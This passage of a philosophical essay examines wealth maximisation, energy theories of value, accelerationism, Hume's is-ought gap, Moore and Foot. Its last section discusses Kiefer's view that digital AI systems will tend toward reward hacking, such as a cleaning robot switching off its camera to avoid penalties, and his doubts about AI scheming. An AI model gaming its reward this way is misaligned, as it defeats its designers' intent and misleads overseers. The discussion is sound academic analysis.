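The reversal is possible because the compensation is only hypothetical and each application of the test uses a different starting point. Scitovsky proposed that a change should count as an improvement only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. This removes the contradiction between any two options, but William Gorman showed in 1955 that with three or more, the test can still rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

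### Buying a ticket and losing

Posner used consent to explain why losers should accept wealth-maximising rules. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has no complaint if the lottery was fair, because the chance of winning compensated them for the risk. *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm* (Posner, 1980) extends this idea into a general defence of efficient rules. If a company moves its factory to another town, for example, house prices fall in the town it leaves. But the owners had probably paid less for their houses because the factory might leave, so the lower price compensated them in advance.

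Posner's most important legal example is road accidents. Under strict liability, a driver who injures someone has to pay even if he was careful. Under a negligence rule, he pays only if he was careless. Suppose everybody drives and runs the same risks, and insurance against both causing and suffering accidents costs £600 a year under strict liability and £500 under negligence. Every driver would then choose the negligence rule before knowing who would be hurt. Someone later injured by a careful driver gets nothing from him, but has been saving £100 a year and could have insured against the injury. Nobody actually agreed to the rule, but Posner compared the reasoning to that of a judge who fills a gap in a contract by asking what the parties would have wanted.

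The philosopher of law Jules Coleman replied in *Efficiency, Utility, and Wealth Maximization* (1980) that compensation does not amount to consent. A family that buys a cheap house below a crumbling dam has received a discount for the danger, but hasn't agreed to let the dam's owner neglect it. If the dam bursts, they can still legitimately complain that he should have repaired it, despite the discount. Similarly, Coleman argued, a Pareto improvement may benefit someone who never consented to it and would have refused if asked.

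Dworkin objected that people who would have agreed to a rule, but never did, have not consented to it even weakly. If the rule would have served their interests, that may be a reason to adopt it, but their hypothetical consent adds nothing to that reason. This seems right, though Posner's accident example is still partly persuasive. A rule that improves every driver's prospects is easy to justify, even to the unlucky ones, without appealing to consent.

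The justification fails for people whose prospects the rule makes worse. A pedestrian too poor to own a car saves nothing on liability insurance, and under a negligence rule she must bear the cost herself when a careful driver hits her. The family that couldn't afford the growth hormone never had a reasonable chance of benefiting. So the argument works best where rich and poor face similar odds, which is also where measuring value in money is least likely to mislead.

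Posner had presented wealth maximisation as combining the best of two traditions by giving some weight to both happiness and consent. The legal scholar Anthony Kronman argued in *Wealth Maximization as a Normative Principle* (1980) that it combines the vices of both traditions and has the virtues of neither. The seizure of Derek's book illustrates his complaint, because it increases wealth while making people less happy and overriding the owner's wishes.

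### How far Posner retreated

Posner had abandoned much of this position by 1990, when he published *The Problems of Jurisprudence*. He now thought the strongest argument for wealth maximisation was pragmatic rather than moral. He argued that societies that rely on markets tend to be prosperous, and that judges are better placed to increase a country's wealth than to decide how to share it out. He conceded that the principle might have no solid philosophical foundation, but compared it to natural science, which nobody abandons because philosophers can't agree on its foundations.

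The comparison with science is limited. Science can do without agreed foundations because its predictions turn out to be true. A wealth-maximising society would have a similar success if its people lived longer, more comfortable and freer lives, but anyone who offers this as evidence is treating wealth as a means to those things. *Posner, Richard (1939–)* reports that Posner calls himself a moral relativist and sees no rational way to reach agreement between people whose moral beliefs differ fundamentally. Someone with that view can recommend efficient laws to people who already want prosperity, but can't tell those who don't that they are mistaken.

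### Efficiency as a secondary aim

Efficiency is easier to defend in a smaller role. In *Equity versus Efficiency* (1990), the economist Julian Le Grand argued that it is a secondary objective, which has meaning only in relation to primary ones such as fairness or health. Suppose a health service wants to treat the sickest patients first and to let patients choose their doctors. It is efficient if it can't do better at one of these without doing worse at the other. On this account nobody can trade fairness against efficiency, because fairness is one of the aims used to judge whether the service is efficient. People who speak of that trade-off usually mean one between fairness and some other aim, such as economic growth.

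The philosopher Joseph Heath gives efficiency a larger role, but only within the market. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he asks why a company may put a rival out of business by cutting prices, when treating a neighbour so ruthlessly would be wrong. He answers that competition drives prices towards costs and directs resources to where people want them. This justification does not cover profits made in ways that defeat that purpose, such as by hiding a defect or dumping waste in a river. Heath leaves the fair distribution of income mainly to the state. Markets that worked perfectly would produce a Pareto-efficient result, but which one would depend on what people owned when trading began.

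Some economists think courts should maximise wealth and leave fairness to taxes and benefits. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the best-known case for this in 1994. Suppose a legal rule favouring poor tenants costs a rich landlord £100 and brings a tenant £70, while £80 of every £100 raised in tax would reach the tenant. The state could drop the rule, tax the landlord £95 and give the tenant £76, which would leave the landlord £5 better off and the tenant £6 better off. This is probably the strongest practical argument for efficient courts, but it depends on the legislature actually making the transfer. If it doesn't, the tenant loses the £70 benefit and may lose her home.

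All three proposals leave the choice of ends to some other moral theory. For Le Grand, efficiency has no meaning until primary objectives are set. Heath's market has to operate within a just state, and Kaplow and Shavell's proposal requires somebody to decide how much the poor should receive. Once those ends are chosen, efficiency is a good guide to means. If a hospital can treat one more patient without making anybody worse off, it is hard to think of a reason to refuse.

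Even this advice can conflict with other things we care about, if "better off" just means "getting what one prefers". In an example Sen gave in 1970, a prude and a less prudish man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the other man read it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides for himself whether to read it, the prude won't and the other man will. Yet both would prefer the prude to read it, so their freedom to choose produces a Pareto-inefficient result. They could sign a contract, but somebody would then have to make the prude read the book, and most of us would rather accept the inefficiency.

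### Why energy cannot replace money

Many of these problems arise because rich people can outbid poor ones, and measuring value in energy instead of money would not by itself change that. Odum's energy ethic called for a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's wealth, and others had already worked out how people might use one. In the 1930s the Technocracy movement in North America proposed replacing money with energy certificates, which every adult would receive in equal amounts and which would expire if unused. Equal shares would have helped the family who needed the growth hormone, whether they were shares of energy or of money.

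An energy theory of value holds that things are worth the energy it takes to make them. In 1980 the ecologist Robert Costanza reported in *Science* that, across most sectors of the American economy, the dollar value of output closely followed the energy used to produce it, directly and indirectly. The match was close only after he included the energy needed to support workers and government. He estimated the workers' share from the goods that households buy, so the energy figures already reflected what people spend. Large industries also tend to sell more and use more energy. The correlation therefore gives little reason to think that energy makes the goods valuable.

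Mainstream economists object that energy is only one of many scarce things. A builder who economised only on energy would leave a crew idle for a week, waiting for a lorry already scheduled to come, rather than send out a van. A price can reflect the crew's time, the land and the van as well as the diesel, and also how much people want the building. The energy used to make a fax machine doesn't make anyone want to buy it.

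The most telling criticism came from Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who had done more than any other economist to bring thermodynamics into economics. In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971), he argued that everything useful has low entropy, and that economic activity uses up low entropy that nobody can replace. He still rejected an energy theory of value. He argued that low entropy is necessary for usefulness but not sufficient, since a poisonous mushroom has low entropy too. He also complained that energy theorists ignored matter, which wears away and scatters, as Weber had said of iron and copper. In physical terms an economy turns valuable resources into waste, which Georgescu-Roegen thought would be absurd if waste were its real product. He held that the real product was the enjoyment of life, which has no unit in physics.

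## Can an "ought" be derived from facts about energy?

Georgescu-Roegen held that the real product of an economy is the enjoyment of life, but he could not have learned that from thermodynamics. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morality often move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought or ought not to be, without explaining the change. He wanted an explanation because it "seems altogether inconceivable" that the second kind of statement could follow from the first.

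Written out in full, the argument from energy looks like this:

1. Physical processes favour futures in which matter captures and uses more free energy.
2. We ought to do what physical processes favour.
3. Therefore, we ought to capture and use more free energy.

Effective accelerationists defend the first premise at length and endorse something like the conclusion, but they seldom state the second premise. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* comes closest when it says the movement's goal is to acknowledge the process of adaptation and "help its acceleration". The evidence for the first premise is weak, since physicists have found no law that makes the most dissipative future the most probable. Even if the first premise were true, the argument would still need the second, which is hard to believe once we apply it to a case.

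### The doctor and the nitrogen cycle

A reader who commented on the *Notes* gave an example. In it, your mother has cancer, and her doctor tells her that he could treat it but that this would be wrong, because it is the "will of the universe" that she die so that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body can nourish younger living things. He then explains the chemistry of decay for the rest of the appointment.

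Suppose a doctor sends a cancer patient home untreated and explains how the nitrogen in her body will be recycled. Everything he tells her may be true. The untreated cancer will probably kill her, and microbes will then recycle her body, so in a plain sense physical processes favour that outcome. If we ought to do what physical processes favour, the doctor is right to send her home.

An accelerationist can reply that the doctor miscalculated. If treatment gave your mother another thirty years at about 100 watts, she would use nearly 100 gigajoules, roughly a hundred times what microbes could extract from her corpse. People are also the species most likely to carry life to other planets, so keeping them alive may serve the process better than letting them decompose.

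This reply correctly concludes that the doctor should treat your mother, but its reason is strange. He should treat her because she will otherwise suffer and die, and he would have the same reason if she were small and ate little. The reply also replaces the second premise, which said that the doctor must do whatever physical processes favour. He must now do whatever leads to the most energy being captured, and the accelerationist hasn't yet given him a reason to care about capturing energy.

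### What logicians have proved

People often summarise Hume's point as "you can't get an ought from an is". Taken as a law of logic, the slogan runs into a problem that the New Zealand philosopher Arthur Prior described in 1960. Pigden (2025), in a review of Gillian Russell's *Barriers to Entailment*, presents it with one of Prior's own examples. Start with a plain fact:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.

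An "either … or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is true, so it follows that:

- Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

If this second statement is a moral one, Prior has derived a moral conclusion from a plain fact. If it isn't, we can use it as a non-moral premise and add another, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England. Together they entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Either way, a valid argument leads from non-moral premises to a moral conclusion.

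The example gives us no reason to harm New Zealanders, because our only reason to accept the "either … or" statement was that tea-drinking is common in England, and the second argument requires us to deny that. But the example does show that the slogan needs more careful wording.

Pigden offered a repair in 1989. The first argument remains valid if we replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs", so its validity doesn't depend on the moral words. He proved that the same is true of any valid argument whose moral words appear only in the conclusion. But he treated "ought" as an ordinary word like "hedgehog", and many logicians think it has a logic of its own, as "all" and "not" do.

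Gillian Russell's repair, set out in *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022) and developed in her 2023 book, allows for this. Logicians often analyse "ought" by imagining possible worlds, some of which count as ideal. On this analysis, people ought to keep their promises if they keep them in every ideal world. Russell calls a sentence normative if we could change it from true to false just by changing which worlds count as ideal. "Tea-drinking is common in England" is not normative, because it describes the actual world and stays true whatever we count as ideal.

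She then proves that non-normative premises never entail a normative conclusion, unless their truth guarantees the conclusion no matter which worlds count as ideal. If the premises and the conclusion are all true, but a different choice of ideal worlds would make the conclusion false, the premises would stay true after that change because they don't depend on the choice. The argument could then have true premises and a false conclusion, so it is invalid.

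The energy argument without its second premise fails in this way:

| Worlds that count as ideal | "Physical processes favour high energy use" | "We ought to use more energy" |
|---|---|---|
| Those with high energy use | True | True |
| Those with low energy use | True | False |

Nothing in physics excludes the second row. Prior's examples are no longer counterexamples. The first argument falls under the exception because, as long as tea-drinking is common in England, his "either … or" statement is true whatever we count as ideal. Together, the second argument's two premises are already normative, because whether both are true depends on which worlds are ideal.

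The exception also explains how facts can limit our duties. In 1964 George Mavrodes pointed out that if "ought" implies "can", then we can infer that someone has no duty to do a thing from the fact that she can't do it. Engineers cannot build an engine that turns all of a furnace's heat into work, so they do no wrong by failing to. Physical limits can rule out a proposed duty, but Mavrodes's principle doesn't imply that engineers ought to build something because they can.

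Critics of accelerationism sometimes take Hume to have shown more than this. As Pigden points out, Russell's proof doesn't support the idea that moral claims are mere opinions. She proves in much the same way that statements about the past never entail substantive statements about the future, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about the future. Her proof shows that the accelerationist's argument is invalid without the second premise, but not that the premise is false.

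To check whether high energy use is good evidence of a good outcome, we would need some other way to tell which outcomes were good, and we would then be using energy only as a proxy. An accelerationist might reply that we can reasonably infer good outcomes from energy use without deducing them, just as we infer from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow. But we trust forecasts of the sunrise because earlier ones came true, and we can't tell whether earlier forecasts of good outcomes came true without a separate standard of goodness.

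### "This uses more energy, but is it good?"

The second premise would be unnecessary if "good" *meant* "uses more energy", just as nobody needs an extra premise to infer that a bachelor is unmarried. G. E. Moore argued against definitions of this kind in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He claimed that whatever natural property someone proposes as the meaning of "good", we can still sensibly ask whether a thing with that property is good. Anyone who asks whether a bachelor is unmarried has failed to understand the word. But the manager of a data centre may know exactly how much power it uses and still wonder whether the town should have built it. "This uses more energy, but is it good?" is an open question, so "good" and "uses more energy" seem to differ in meaning.

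According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Henry Sidgwick had already used a form of this argument in passing, against Jeremy Bentham and Herbert Spencer. Moore made the argument central and called the mistake of identifying goodness with a natural property the "naturalistic fallacy". He found this mistake in Bentham, who identified the good with pleasure, and in thinkers who appealed to evolution.

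Moore's main example of evolutionary ethics was Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest". In "Naturalistic Ethics", the second chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore examines Spencer's claim that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative. Spencer argued that such conduct is more *evolved*, then called it better without noticing that this was a separate claim. In Darwin's theory, the survivors are only the fittest to survive. Moore observed that if the Earth cooled, the same theory could explain why some species we consider far inferior had outlived us.

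Moore admitted that Spencer was not the clearest case and thought the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau would have been a better one. Elsewhere Spencer wrote that more evolved conduct is better only if life brings more pleasure than pain. On that view, pleasure is what matters, and evolution is at most a sign of it. It may also be a misleading sign because, as Moore pointed out, a small amount of very happy life could contain more pleasure than a huge amount of life barely worth living. Energy use may mislead in the same way, since a village of contented people may use far less energy than a city of miserable ones.

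Vidal, whose thermodynamic values resemble those of the accelerationists, replies to this criticism in *The Beginning and the End*. He thinks everybody moves from facts to values sooner or later, so the real issue is how to commit the naturalistic fallacy, not whether to. In 1851 Spencer attacked laws that protected the poor, arguing that society naturally "excretes" its weaker members and that the laws interfered with this. Vidal rejects that inference, but he asks who would challenge the inference from "humans need biodiversity" to "we should promote biodiversity".

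Hardly anyone would, but that is because most of us silently add the premise that people's needs matter. Spencer's inference needs a different premise, that we ought not to interfere when nature disposes of the weak, and most of us reject it. Once we write both premises down, neither argument is fallacious, and we can see that the decent argument differs from the cruel one in its moral premise. Vidal is right that ethics must use facts, but his own examples suggest that facts alone never establish what we ought to do.

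### Water, H₂O and goodness

A well-known weakness of Moore's argument is that a good definition can be informative. A child who already recognises circles might sensibly wonder whether every point on a circle is equally far from the centre, and learn something when told that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that critics have accused Moore of relying on this puzzle, which philosophers call the paradox of analysis.

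A further reply does not depend on defining "good." In the 1780s, when chemists first proposed that water was made of two gases, people who understood the word "water" could still ask whether it was. Yet water was H₂O, as chemists discovered by experiment. In the 1980s, Richard Boyd and other philosophers argued that goodness might likewise be a natural property whose nature we have to discover. If they are right, someone could accept everything Moore said about the *word* "good" and still maintain that goodness is in fact energy use.

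This is a good reply, and it means that the open question can't refute an energy theory on its own. But the chemists had evidence. When they passed an electric current through water, every sample they tried yielded two volumes of hydrogen for each volume of oxygen. The composition of water also helps explain why it boils and freezes at the temperatures it does. Someone who identifies goodness with energy use needs comparable evidence.

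If two things are identical, one can't change while the other stays the same. For example, nobody can add water to a bucket without adding H₂O. Two operations of equal length in the same theatre use nearly the same amount of energy, even if one patient is anaesthetised and the other is awake and in agony. Yet the second operation is far worse because of what happens to the patient. This supports identifying goodness with welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, and counts against identifying it with energy use.

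Goodness may not consist only in welfare. A cruel man's enjoyment of his cruelty raises his welfare, but many of us doubt that this makes anything better. Boyd instead proposed a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship and cooperation, and that tend to sustain one another. Defenders of such views have to argue about difficult cases, whereas the energy theory gives the wrong result even for ordinary surgery.

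Its defender could insist that our judgments about the two patients are mistaken. Chemists sometimes correct ordinary opinion, such as when they tell a prospector that his gold is iron pyrites. He should believe them because their theory explains much else, including why his nuggets shatter under a hammer. An energy theorist would need a theory with comparable successes to tell the conscious patient that her operation went no worse than the other patient's, and would also have to explain why nearly everyone has been wrong about pain.

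Some philosophers also doubt that "good" works like "water". In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a planet whose inhabitants use a word like our "good" to recommend actions, but apply it by a different standard. Suppose that standard is energy use. If "good" named whatever property its speakers track, we and they would be discussing different subjects, like people who use "bank" for a building and for the side of a river. But if they recommended operating without anaesthetic because it used more energy, most of us would think we disagreed with them. Naturalists have answers to this argument, which philosophers still dispute, but those answers would at best leave open the possibility that goodness is *some* natural property.

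### Do surviving values favour growth?

Accelerationists have their own reply to Hume, which in its shortest form is a pun on "ought", as its author admitted. Thermodynamic equations describe what ought to happen, in the sense that a train ought to arrive by six. This "ought" means only "probably will" and doesn't imply that the outcome is good. A ninety-year-old man will probably die within ten years, but nobody has a duty to make sure that he does.

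There is a more serious argument behind the pun. People judge what they ought to do by their values, and they take most of their values from their culture. Cultures compete, and those whose values help their members multiply and prosper will spread, while the others will shrink or disappear. In the long run, the surviving values will therefore favour growth. Since this competition is a product of dissipative adaptation, what people think they ought to do will converge on what thermodynamics makes probable.

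The forecast is doubtful, because a culture can grow without using much energy. The Amish of North America avoid most modern machinery and use far less energy than their neighbours, yet their numbers double about every twenty years. Benedictine monks have no children, but their order has lasted about fifteen centuries by recruiting new members. Selection may favour values that win and keep adherents, but those values need not lead people to use more energy.

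Even if the forecast were correct, it would only explain why people in the future approved of growth, not justify their approval. Slavery existed for thousands of years in societies that often conquered their neighbours, and their success may help to explain why so many people thought slavery acceptable. Nobody now regards that success as a point in slavery's favour, and future victories wouldn't justify a moral view either. In 1945 Karl Popper criticised followers of Marx who held that the morality of the winning side must be the right one, a view he called moral futurism. Someone who felt sure in 1940 that Hitler would win the war had reason to be afraid, and perhaps to emigrate, but not to think Hitler was right.

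An explanation of this kind can even weaken a belief. If every newspaper in a country calls the president honest, and you then learn that he closed the ones that didn't, you should stop treating their agreement as evidence, because the surviving papers would praise him either way. Similarly, if cultures that approve of growth outlast the rest whether or not growth is good, then the popularity of growth is not evidence that it is good. Such arguments have become common in moral philosophy. Nuccetelli observes in *Moral Knowledge* that their proponents can now claim to need neither a definition of a moral term nor an inference from "is" to "ought", so Moore's objections don't apply.

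The accelerationist can answer that selection shaped all our values, including sympathy for slaves and patients, so a critic of growth has no better justification. This is partly right. If the history of our values discredits every one of them, the critic has no basis for objecting to growth, but the accelerationist has no basis for recommending it either. If some values survive reflection on where they came from, we have to examine them one by one, as the abolitionists did when they used a widely shared belief about cruelty to challenge a widely shared belief about slaves.

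Vidal makes a bolder claim, that fitness is "tautologically a good value, because it implies survival". But the tautology is only that fit things tend to survive. Someone can accept that tapeworms are fit and still deny, without contradiction, that their survival is good.

### Law or tendency

Accelerationists describe the process they want to serve as something like a law of physics, but also as something that governments might obstruct. John Stuart Mill explained why it cannot be both in his 1874 essay *Nature*. "Nature" can mean everything that happens, or only what happens without human interference. In the first sense, we follow nature whatever we do, since a person who swallows poison obeys the same chemical laws as one who eats bread. In the second sense, Mill thought, following nature would be absurd, because the point of acting is to change what would otherwise happen.

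If maximising dissipation is a physical law, like the conservation of energy, nobody can break it. A town will dissipate as much energy as the law requires whether it powers its hospital, powers a data centre or leaves the power station shut, so telling its councillors to obey the law doesn't help them choose.

Mill suggests how a law that nobody can break might still offer guidance. We can't help obeying the laws of nature, but we can choose whether to be guided by them. A man crossing a narrow bridge with no parapet obeys the law of gravitation even if he falls, but he can use what he knows about balance to stay on. In the same way, it is sensible to study thermodynamics. But as Mill says, this is a rule of prudence, about fitting means to ends. It is as useful to a saboteur trying to wreck a power station as to the engineer who runs it.

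The *Notes* suggest a different answer, that the outcome is fixed and people can only affect how soon it arrives. In that case the law doesn't determine the speed, and accelerationists need a reason to prefer a faster one. That reason can't be that the outcome is inevitable, just as the fact that all patients eventually die doesn't give a doctor a reason to hasten their deaths.

Accelerationists can find some support in standard deontic logic, where anything necessary counts as obligatory because whatever is true in every possible world is also true in every ideal one. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, concludes that Hume's Law is false as it stands, while Russell treats such cases as falling under her exception. If maximum dissipation were necessary in this sense, we ought to bring it about, but only in the way that we ought to see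 to it that seven is a prime number. Nobody could fail in such a duty, so it would not need a movement to promote it.

If dissipation is instead only a tendency, which people can resist, then the advice to go along with it has some content, but we still need a reason to follow it. Rivers tend to flood and infections tend to spread, and we build dykes and vaccinate children to stop them. Mill remarks that nearly everything we hang or imprison people for is among "nature's every-day performances".

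Accelerationists can argue that if the tendency produced life, minds and cities, perhaps we should trust it to go on producing good things. But it would also have produced smallpox. Moore allowed that someone could believe, without any fallacy, that evolution has been progress on the whole. But he pointed out that this is already a moral judgment, and that it doesn't show that every change was an improvement. To learn which changes to continue, we would have to compare their results by some standard other than evolution. He added that evolution towards higher forms of life is a temporary process that depended on particular conditions, and that under other conditions the same laws would lead to our extinction.

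Another possible reason is that resistance will fail. This matters if it is true, since a village shouldn't ruin itself to maintain a dyke that the sea will breach next winter. But the villagers should give up the dyke because of what it would cost them, and they would still be sorry to lose their homes. If the dyke would hold for another century, they might well think it worth building. (Some philosophers look for standards in what it is to be alive, which is a separate argument from one about what physics makes likely.)

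Moore thought that evolutionary ethics was appealing because of a double confusion. People respect evolution because they take it for a law of nature, and they respect laws of nature because they imagine that this desirable process is one of them. Something similar may happen with energy. The second law of thermodynamics has great authority, but it doesn't imply that anything is worth pursuing. The growth of civilisation over the last two centuries has been desirable in many ways, but it is a period of history, not a law. When someone discusses both at once, it is easy to credit each with the merits of the other.

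Accelerationists could avoid the dilemma by no longer appealing to nature and saying instead that capturing and using energy is good for its own sake, with no deeper premise behind it. Hume's observation would count against them no more than it counts against people who think pleasure is good for its own sake, since they can't deduce their starting point from facts either. This is probably the most defensible version of the view, but it makes the physics irrelevant. Energy use would be equally good whether matter tended to settle into states that absorb a lot of energy or very little. The claim would therefore have to be plausible in its own right. People who think pain is bad can give the example of a toothache, and most people who have had one will agree. It is hard to think of a similar example to support the claim that using energy is good even when it benefits no one.

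## Are living things committed to valuing energy by being alive?

A toothache is bad only for creatures that can feel it, but every living thing dies if it runs out of free energy. Some philosophers and biologists think that facts like this create standards of success and failure that nobody had to choose. They were not defending an energy standard, but someone who wanted to could build on their work like this:

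1. An organism exists only as long as it takes in free energy.
2. Its parts and activities can therefore succeed or fail at keeping it going.
3. So nature contains a standard that held before anyone adopted it.
4. By that standard, energy is good for the organism.
5. Living things, including people, are therefore committed to valuing energy, and ought to capture as much of it as they can.

This approach is more promising than an appeal to what physics makes likely. Unlike a stone that wears away, a heart that stops has failed at something. If organisms already contain an "ought", nobody has to derive it from facts that contain none.

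### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Doctors find the sound useful, but only pumping is the heart's function. Many philosophers explain the difference by natural selection. On their view, a heart's function is whatever earlier hearts did that caused animals with hearts to survive. In 2002 Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard objected that this makes a function depend entirely on the past, so knowing the function doesn't help us understand what the heart does for the animal that has it now. They looked for functions instead in the way an organism keeps itself going.

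Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, turned this idea into a definition, starting from a candle flame. The flame vaporises wax, keeps the temperature high enough for burning, and creates a draught that pulls in oxygen, so it helps maintain the conditions it needs to exist. Mossio and his colleagues call this circle "closure" and argue that it creates a norm, since the process must behave in a certain way or stop.

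They do not think the parts of a flame have functions, because they all help maintain it in the same way. An organism, however, produces different structures that do different jobs. On their definition, a trait has a function if it helps maintain this kind of organisation and the organisation in turn produces and maintains the trait. The heart qualifies because it helps maintain the body by circulating blood, and the body produces and nourishes the heart. This explains both why the heart is there and why a heart that pumps weakly is working badly.

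Reproduction is harder to fit in, because a Pacific salmon dies soon after spawning and her eggs do nothing to maintain her. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, reply that parents and offspring belong to a single organisation that maintains itself across generations. That is reasonable, but then we can no longer use the standard to judge what is good for the individual salmon. A similar problem arises inside a body. Cells between the fingers of a human embryo destroy themselves, which helps the embryo by letting its fingers separate. There seem to be several natural standards, and they can conflict.

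### Sugar and the bacterium

Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela (2002) argue in *Life after Kant* that meaning and value are real biological features, which arise as a living thing produces and maintains itself. Many people since Kant have thought instead that observers read purposes into organisms. Sugar is only a molecule, but it is food to a bacterium that lives on it. Biologists of this "enactive" school use the term *sense-making* for the process by which an organism's surroundings come to matter to it. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* defends the related conclusion that self-maintenance lets us fit purposes into ordinary causal explanations.

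Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that self-production alone is all or nothing. A starving bacterium is still producing itself until it dies. For things to go better or worse for it, he argued, it must also be able to register whether its condition is improving and adjust what it does. Bacteria can do this, since they swim towards higher concentrations of sugar. But *E. coli* will also swim towards methylaspartate, a chemical it can't use as food, because its sensors respond to it as they do to a nutrient. So what is good for a bacterium is not simply whatever attracts it.

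This makes a fair case for the first four steps, as long as "good for" means only "helps to keep going". A critic can still ask why keeping going should count as success. An organism also gives off heat and eventually decays, and nobody regards those as its goals. Mossio and his colleagues answer that the system would not exist if its activity did not maintain it. But that may explain only why the systems around us are good at lasting, not why they are supposed to last. Their account also implies that a forest fire has a norm. Di Paolo's extra condition would exclude the fire, since a fire does not monitor how it is doing.

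### Good roots and good people

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), the English philosopher Philippa Foot argued that moral judgments have the same structure as judgments about defects in plants and animals. An oak with shallow roots is defective because of how oaks live, though shallow roots suit other plants. A wolf that eats the kill without joining the hunt is defective in a similar way. She thought that people can't live well without trusting one another, so someone who breaks promises lightly is defective as a human being. She used the story of an explorer who had promised never to photograph his servant. He once found the man asleep and could have photographed him without anyone knowing, but he kept his promise.

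Foot offers little support to an energy theorist, because she denied that a good human life consists only of surviving and reproducing. She admired people whom the Nazis executed for resisting them, even though those people would have lived longer and used more energy if they had complied.

Foot's theory also has a well-known difficulty. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs, which makes their mothers ready to breed with him sooner. If this is part of how lions live, a male that spares the cubs looks defective on her theory. Foot can reply that people differ from lions because they can recognise reasons and act on them. This seems right, but then we need to know which reasons people have, and we can't learn that by studying what organisms need.

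### Two quantities called free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* may seem to offer more direct support. It holds that anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were minimising a quantity called *variational free energy*. This quantity measures how badly a creature's expectations fit what it senses:

variational free energy = surprise + error in its beliefs

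Surprise here is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the creature gave to what it now senses. The error measures how far its beliefs are from the best conclusion it could draw.

Suppose you think that it rains on 20 per cent of nights, and that the pavement is wet after 90 per cent of rainy nights and 10 per cent of dry ones. You then expect a wet pavement on 26 per cent of mornings, so seeing one has a surprise of −ln 0.26, or 1.35. Given the wet pavement, the probability that it rained is 69 per cent. Your variational free energy is the surprise plus the error in your belief. If you believe the 69 per cent figure, the error is zero and the total is 1.35. If you still believe the chance was 20 per cent, the error is 0.52 and the total is 1.86. None of these numbers is in joules. A creature can also lower the total by acting, as when a lizard that "expects" to be warm moves into the sun.

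Variational free energy takes its name from a mathematical resemblance. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) notes that its formula has the same form as the Helmholtz free energy of thermodynamics, an energy term minus an entropy term. But in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston and his colleagues say the two are different kinds of thing. The entropy in the variational formula is the uncertainty in the creature's beliefs about the outside world. Minimising variational free energy increases that entropy, and usually reduces the entropy of the creature's internal states.

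In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston treats variational free energy as a property of a single system and thermodynamic free energy as an average over many, and he derives a link between them for systems in a steady state. *It is useful to analyze correlation graphs* (2022) reports that the two move in opposite directions in living things, because an organism that keeps its variational free energy low also builds and maintains a body that stores thermodynamic free energy. Friston's principle is therefore not an instruction to run down thermodynamic free energy, nor is it an instruction to capture more energy.

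### Could a computer want anything?

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, connects physics and motivation much more closely. He asks what an AI system would need in order to value anything, rather than only behave as if it did. He uses "deep alignment" to mean agreement between people and a system that really has values.

Kiefer argues that knowledge is easy to come by, because any physical trace can store it, but a desire has to start an action from within. He thinks living things can have desires because random motion inside them affects what the whole organism does. The general tendency towards higher entropy moves them, and the structure of their bodies channels that tendency. He therefore describes motivation as *constrained entropy maximisation*, which roughly means keeping as many possibilities open as one's structure allows.

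One of the models he cites, "empowerment", shows what this could mean. An agent seeks situations where its actions have effects that are varied but under its control:

empowerment = uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty that remains once the action is known

A woman who chooses equally often among four rooms, and always reaches the one she chooses, scores 2 bits. If the doors lead to rooms at random, she scores 2 − 2, or zero. She also scores zero if she is locked in one room.

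Kiefer argues that digital computers can simulate such an agent but can't be one. They work only because engineers suppress the jostling, so that every transistor gives a clean 0 or 1. He compares a program to a sign made of flaming letters, where the fire has nothing to do with the message. He thinks real motivation would require hardware whose physical fluctuations *are* the system's uncertainty, so that the program could not exist without the machine. For such systems, his working hypothesis is that the two free energies are identical except for their units. Friston and his colleagues' answer gives some reason to doubt this hypothesis.

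Kiefer's main prediction is *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot that loses points for every mess it sees may switch off its camera. Other things being equal, he expects this to become more common as digital systems become more capable, because they have no other motive to hold them back. He also expects that, unlike people who deliberately change their habits, these systems will have no reason to rewrite their own basic controls. He doubts that they will become successful schemers, and thinks the more immediate danger is that people will trust them as agents when they aren't agents.

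Kiefer's case is conceptual, and he reports no experiment of his own. He cites a study in which groups of embryos withstood disruption better than single ones, which suggests that living things cooperate across scales but provides little evidence about desire. Reward hacking supports his explanation no more than it supports the usual one, that the designers rewarded the wrong thing. The models of curiosity he relies on have produced exploratory behaviour in virtual environments, so the behaviour, at least, doesn't seem to need special hardware. A better test would be to give the same task and reward to a digital system and to one built on noisy analogue hardware, and see which hacked its reward more. Even then, it would be hard to tell real values from a good imitation. *The Specification Trap* (2025), which draws a similar distinction, concedes that it offers no way to do so.

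Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also traces values to self-production and agrees that language models have no goals of their own. But he thinks they absorb human values from their training text, and that the practical task is to get them to apply those values well.

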